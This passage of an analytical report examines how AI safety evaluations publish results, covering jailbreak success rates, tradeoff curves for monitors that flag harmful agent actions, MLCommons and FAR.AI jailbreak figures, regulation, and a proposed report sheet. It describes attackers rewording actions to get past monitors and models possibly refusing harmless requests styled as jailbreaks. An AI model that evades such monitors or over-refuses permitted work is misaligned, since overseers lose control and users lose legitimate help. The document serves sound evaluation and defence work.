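A buyer can't use these figures to compare the two companies, even if they are all correct. The more detailed disclosure can also look worse. A reader who sees one product with an attack success rate of 50% after 200 attempts and another with a robustness score of 0.963 may choose the second, although an attacker with 200 attempts might break it just as often. This gives developers a reason to publish only the single-attempt figure.

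Buyers also need to know how testers treat refusals. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 served as a fallback and answered the prompts Fable 5 refused, but it dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The ranking with the fallback is relevant to customers who keep it on, while those who need Fable 5's own abilities in a filtered subject should look at the results without it.

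### What the rules ask for

The rules that apply to these systems mostly require assessments without specifying a metric. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require false positive rates or curves, so a developer could comply with single scores. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could confirm that a published score is accurate even if it omits the error rate a user needs.

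The federal government's process is less public. The Atlantic Council notes that the June executive order uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models it covers. The order called for a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised this framework in early August but declined to publish it. Developers and the public therefore can't check whether officials look at error rates.

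The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. "Reliable" suggests low error rates, and "robust" suggests that detection should survive editing. But the Act sets no maximum rate for false positives or false negatives, and it doesn't specify how much editing a mark must survive. Two providers could both describe their watermarks as reliable even if one had a false positive rate of 1% and the other 0.001%.

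*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025, puts ε and the unit of privacy at the centre of an evaluation. The unit determines whether the guarantee covers a single record or everything a person contributed. Someone who contributed four records under a guarantee for single records has much weaker protection than the published ε indicates. The guidelines don't require data holders to report an attacker's error rates or a tradeoff curve, although anyone can calculate limits on those rates from ε and δ.

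| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Error rates or a curve? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published thresholds and summaries of risk assessments | Neither |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI content | Effective, robust and reliable marking | Neither, though "reliable" implies low error rates |
| NIST guidelines on differential privacy | ε and the unit of privacy | Neither directly, but ε and δ limit the error rates |

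### Do people understand the numbers?

More detailed reporting helps only if readers can use it. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways of explaining ε to the public. They asked 963 survey participants to imagine being asked to share sensitive information under differential privacy. Some participants saw the odds, in words or as a picture. Others saw examples of possible outputs from the system, or a standard description of differential privacy that left out ε.

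The explanations based on odds worked better than either the sample outputs or the standard description. People given information about ε were also more willing to share their data than those given the standard description. Their willingness fell as the protection got weaker, so they were responding to the strength of the guarantee and not just to its reassuring name.

The odds explanation is close to a point on a tradeoff curve. It gives the number of outputs in 100 that would lead an observer to the sensitive conclusion if the person shares their data, and the number if they don't. These are a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Participants could evidently make some use of these rates once somebody had translated ε for them.

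Doctors have more practice with error rates, but many still struggle to combine them with a base rate. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, asked 48 physicians to estimate the chance that a patient with a positive test result had the disease. About 10% of their answers were correct when the problem used percentages, compared with 46% when it presented the same facts as counts of patients.

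Counts help because they already include the base rate. Readers can calculate precision from "Of 1,060 alarms, 60 are real" with one division, while a TPR of 60%, an FPR of 0.1% and a base rate of 0.01% require the whole formula. Many readers still make mistakes with counts, however. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined two decades of experiments comparing the two formats. It found that the share of correct answers rose from about 4% with probabilities to only 24% with counts.

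These studies tested pairs of rates and short word problems on members of the public, students and doctors. They didn't test full tradeoff curves on regulators or companies choosing a monitor, who have more time and can ask a specialist. An experiment could show these regulators and companies the same two products, with either single scores or curves, and check how often they choose the product that suits their base rate and costs. The Fable 5 case can't replace that experiment, because the officials' own evaluations remain unpublished.

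## When is one number enough, and what should a report contain?

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% use a single rate, the share of cases that pass or fail, as their only or main measure, typically without a confidence interval. They criticize this practice, but single rates have advantages that curves lack.

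### What single numbers do well

A single number can rank products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every tested domain cost an estimated $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. A journalist or a minister can understand this comparison at once, but might learn little from four effort curves.

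Regulators can also write a single number into a rule. China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. A provider that scores 85% fails, whatever it says about base rates or costs. A rule based on a whole curve would have to specify which part of it matters, so it would still use only a few numbers. Because a service could score 100% by refusing every question, the standard also requires providers to answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or harmful content.

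A single number makes change over time easy to see, provided the test stays the same. When two products' tradeoff curves cross, each vendor can truthfully advertise the part where its own product is ahead. Customers can avoid some of these arguments by choosing the number to compare in advance.

Gomez and colleagues want a summary of a privacy guarantee to be short, rank mechanisms correctly and lose little of the information in the full curve. They think such a summary works well for regulators who set limits, while researchers sometimes need the full curve. Most safety scores are short, but they often fail the other two requirements.

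### When one number is enough

One number is enough if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The curves under comparison don't cross.
- The curve belongs to a known family in which one parameter determines the whole shape.
- The decision fixed the operating point before anyone ran the test.

The invented monitors from the first section illustrate these conditions. Monitor A catches 60%, 70% and 80% of bad actions at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and monitor B catches 5%, 50% and 95% at the same FPRs.

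If one monitor had a higher TPR at every FPR, the AUC and the TPR at any single FPR would all rank the two correctly. The curves for A and B cross at an FPR of about 6%, so no single number can rank them for everyone. A is always ahead below 6%, so a service that can't tolerate a higher FPR could compare them at any FPR in that range. But a single number doesn't show whether the curves cross, so evaluators have to measure both curves first.

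The same problem affects the leaderboard. FAR.AI's headline figures are for a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A gap of over a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models may well remain when attackers are experts, but a small gap might not. Readers also can't use the figures to rank Fable 5 against Sol, because both prices are only lower limits.

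Neither monitor meets the condition about known families. Suppose an evaluator measured both at an FPR of 10%, assumed Gaussian curves and predicted the TPR at 0.1%:

| Monitor | Measured TPR at FPR 10% | Predicted TPR at FPR 0.1% | Actual TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 17% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 43% | 5% |

The evaluator would recommend B to a service that should buy A. A data holder can check that μ fits DP-SGD, but an evaluator of a monitor would have to measure several points on the tradeoff curve to check a Gaussian fit, and she could then publish the curve from those points.

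The condition about the operating point does hold for the service in the first section, whose staff can review only 0.1% of harmless actions. That service can choose A from the TPR at that FPR alone. The same number doesn't help a service that can tolerate an FPR of 10%, so the evaluator has to explain why she chose 0.1%.

The evaluator also has to choose the threshold before seeing the results. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) show that choosing it afterwards tends to overstate the TPR. They pooled data on 44,503 people who had answered a depression questionnaire, drew 4,000 simulated studies of 100 to 1,000 people each, and picked the cutoff that looked best in each study. On average, the studies overstated the questionnaire's TPR, especially the small ones. In similar research on another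 questionnaire, the average overstatement was seven percentage points with 100 people and one point with 1,000. Tests of monitors often have few positive cases too, so an evaluator who picks the best-looking threshold afterwards could easily overstate the TPR.

### Objections to curves

Testing at many levels of effort can take a lot of work, but an evaluator who scores each case once with a detector can calculate the error rates at every threshold from those scores. Similarly, a jailbreak test that runs up to some number of attempts also gives the results for every smaller number. Maple and colleagues, who proposed Union Coverage, point out that researchers often try several combinations of attack settings to find the best one, so reporting the others adds little work. Researchers don't have to test every possible combination.

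An evaluator can also estimate success at a large number of attempts from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats a request's chance of success as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If k of n attempts at a request succeed, the updated parameters are α + k and β + n − k. Under this model, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts is

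1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The single-attempt rate is α / (α + β), which is 1% both for α = 1 and β = 99 and for α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. After 100 attempts, however, the success rate is 50% with α = 1 and 22% with α = 0.1, where more of the requests almost never work. The evaluator therefore needs enough attempts per request to estimate both parameters, and her estimate may be far off if the Beta distribution fits badly.

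These replies answer most of the objection about cost, except when attackers adapt, because each extra level of effort may then require a new search or more hours from human experts. An evaluator may be able to test only two or three levels, which is still more informative than testing one.

Another objection is that published detail helps attackers. A tradeoff curve contains only rates, and an attacker who knows that a monitor misses 40% of bad actions still doesn't know how to get past it. A breakdown by type of attack is riskier because it can show which technique to try on which model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results for each category of attack only as averages over all the models. It also withholds the prompts and code, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass the test.

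In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities that addresses this objection. A developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body. The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold attack material, but not error rates.

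Authors can also choose flattering axes or ranges. On ordinary axes, the region where A beats B fills only about a sixteenth of the plot's width, so B's vendor would have good reason to use them. But someone who reports a single number can be just as selective, and readers can't see what was left out. Brooke Levis studied this in a 2016 conference abstract published in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. Of 13 studies of the depression questionnaire, 11 published its accuracy at the standard cutoff, but only three to six published it at any other cutoff. When she calculated the TPR from the studies' underlying data, it was close to the published estimate at the standard cutoff but differed by 5% to 15% at every other cutoff.

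A standard point and access to the underlying data both protected readers in that case. The reply to this objection therefore holds if a standard fixes the curve's axes and range, or if evaluators release their scores. Otherwise, a curve can mislead as much as a single number.

A final objection to curves is that readers may pick one point anyway. Many should, since a service with a fixed review budget needs only the point that matches that budget. The objection is stronger for readers who don't know which point applies to them, because they may rely on whichever figure the vendor emphasises. That is a good reason for the evaluator to publish a headline number with the curve.

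### How MLCommons reports jailbreaks

MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in 2026. It tests eight openly available models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each model first gets the plain requests, then versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The model gets one message at a time, and the attacker can't adapt to its replies. The published results cover 11 attacks.

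An automated judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation.

The benchmark keeps the attack success rate because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work. It also reports the baseline rate, which is the share of violations when the model gets the plain request. The difference between the two rates is the Resilience Gap. Each model also gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how its violation rate compares with a reference model's.

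| Hazard | Violations, plain requests | Violations under attack | Resilience Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attack success rate alone would make the four hazards look almost the same. Comparison with the baselines shows that the attacks greatly weakened the models' refusals to help with violent crime but did not increase violations involving sexual content overall. The baselines are rough, however. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

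The average gap also hides large differences between models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones had fewer violations under attack than with plain requests. Those three larger models may be robust, they may not have understood the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. They may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. The evaluators could test for this by measuring each model's false positive rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests written in the same style.

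The judge's error rates are a bigger problem. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. At that rate, it would report violations in about 38% of answers from a model that never gave a harmful one, yet the benchmark's overall violation rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have had a lower rate of false alarms on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, perhaps because the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the results. If the judge also wrongly flags jailbroken answers more often than ordinary ones, part of the Resilience Gap is also an artefact.

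Maple, Yucel and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat the absolute rates as precise, but that the judge was stable enough for relative grades. They are withholding each model's per-hazard results until they can report them with margins of error.

Comparisons with the previous version of the benchmark would also be misleading. According to MLCommons, none of the 39 models tested in version 0.5 had a jailbreak score as good as its safety rating. The average gap for text models was 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0, but the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. A reader who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that models had become much safer.

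In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for a different pair of results, from before and after the developer adds safeguards. They illustrated this with four older models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the chemistry questions. Someone who broke through o1's safeguards would therefore gain more than someone who broke through Gemini's, which the compliance rates alone don't show.

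The two proposals complement each other. MLCommons measures how much an attack weakens a model with its usual safeguards, while the test run before safeguards are added shows how much harm is possible if those safeguards fail completely. Neither produces a curve, because each has only two conditions.

### A report sheet

The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues covers much of what a good report needs. It has entries for the number of test items, the uncertainty of the results, the safeguards in use and a comparison of any automated grader with human ones. It also covers which results would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance. But it is designed for tests of what a model can do, so it has no entries for false positive rates or attacker effort.

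The sheet below adds them and is filled in for an invented test of monitor A. In this test, the attackers could reword each harmful action up to 100 times to get it past the monitor.

| Entry | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The defender, who wants both error rates to be low |
| Unit counted | One agent action |
| Cases | 30,000 harmless actions from ordinary traffic and 200 harmful ones written by testers |
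| Without the safeguard | All 200 harmful actions succeed when the monitor is off |
| Curve | Logarithmic FPR axis with 95% intervals, ending at an FPR of 0.03% (ten false alarms) |
| Attacker effort | 1, 10 and 100 versions of each harmful action |
| Judge | A language model that decides whether a reworded action still does harm (TPR 95%, FPR 2%, from 300 labelled examples) |
| Headline number, chosen before the test | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% against ten versions |
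| Reason | Staff can review about 1,000 false alarms a day, and an attacker can try about ten versions before they respond |
| Data released | Every score with its label, but not the text of the harmful actions, which an independent institute has checked |

The results table gives three points from each curve. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the 200 harmful actions for which the monitor flagged every version that still did harm.

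| FPR, with 95% interval | TPR, 1 version | TPR, 10 versions | TPR, 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (0.07% to 0.14%) | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| 1% (0.9% to 1.1%) | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% (9.7% to 10.3%) | 80% | 72% | 60% |

The headline number is 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52%. The evaluator should also express it as counts, because Yu and colleagues show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in real-world risk once we account for how often dangerous cases occur. If 100 of a million daily actions are harmful and attackers each try ten versions, the monitor would catch about 45 of the harmful actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Given the interval for the FPR, the false alarms could range from roughly 700 to 1,400, so the service may need more reviewers than it planned for.

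As in jailbreak tests, the judge's false positives add up over many attempts. If a judge with a 2% false positive rate sees 100 harmless versions of an action, there is an 87% chance that it will label at least one harmful, which could make the monitor look worse than it is. A person should check every version counted as an evasion.

Other services can use the sheet without accepting the headline number. A service that runs automatic checks on every alarm could look at the row for an FPR of 10%, and one that expects persistent attackers could look at the last column. To choose between A and B, they would need a sheet for B based on the same cases and attackers.

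An evaluator who can't afford to complete the whole sheet should still release the scores and labels and describe where the cases came from. Anyone can then calculate the curve for unmodified actions, its intervals and the expected cost for their own service. These data don't show how the monitor would perform against a more determined attacker, so an evaluator with money for one more test should run it at a second level of attacker effort.
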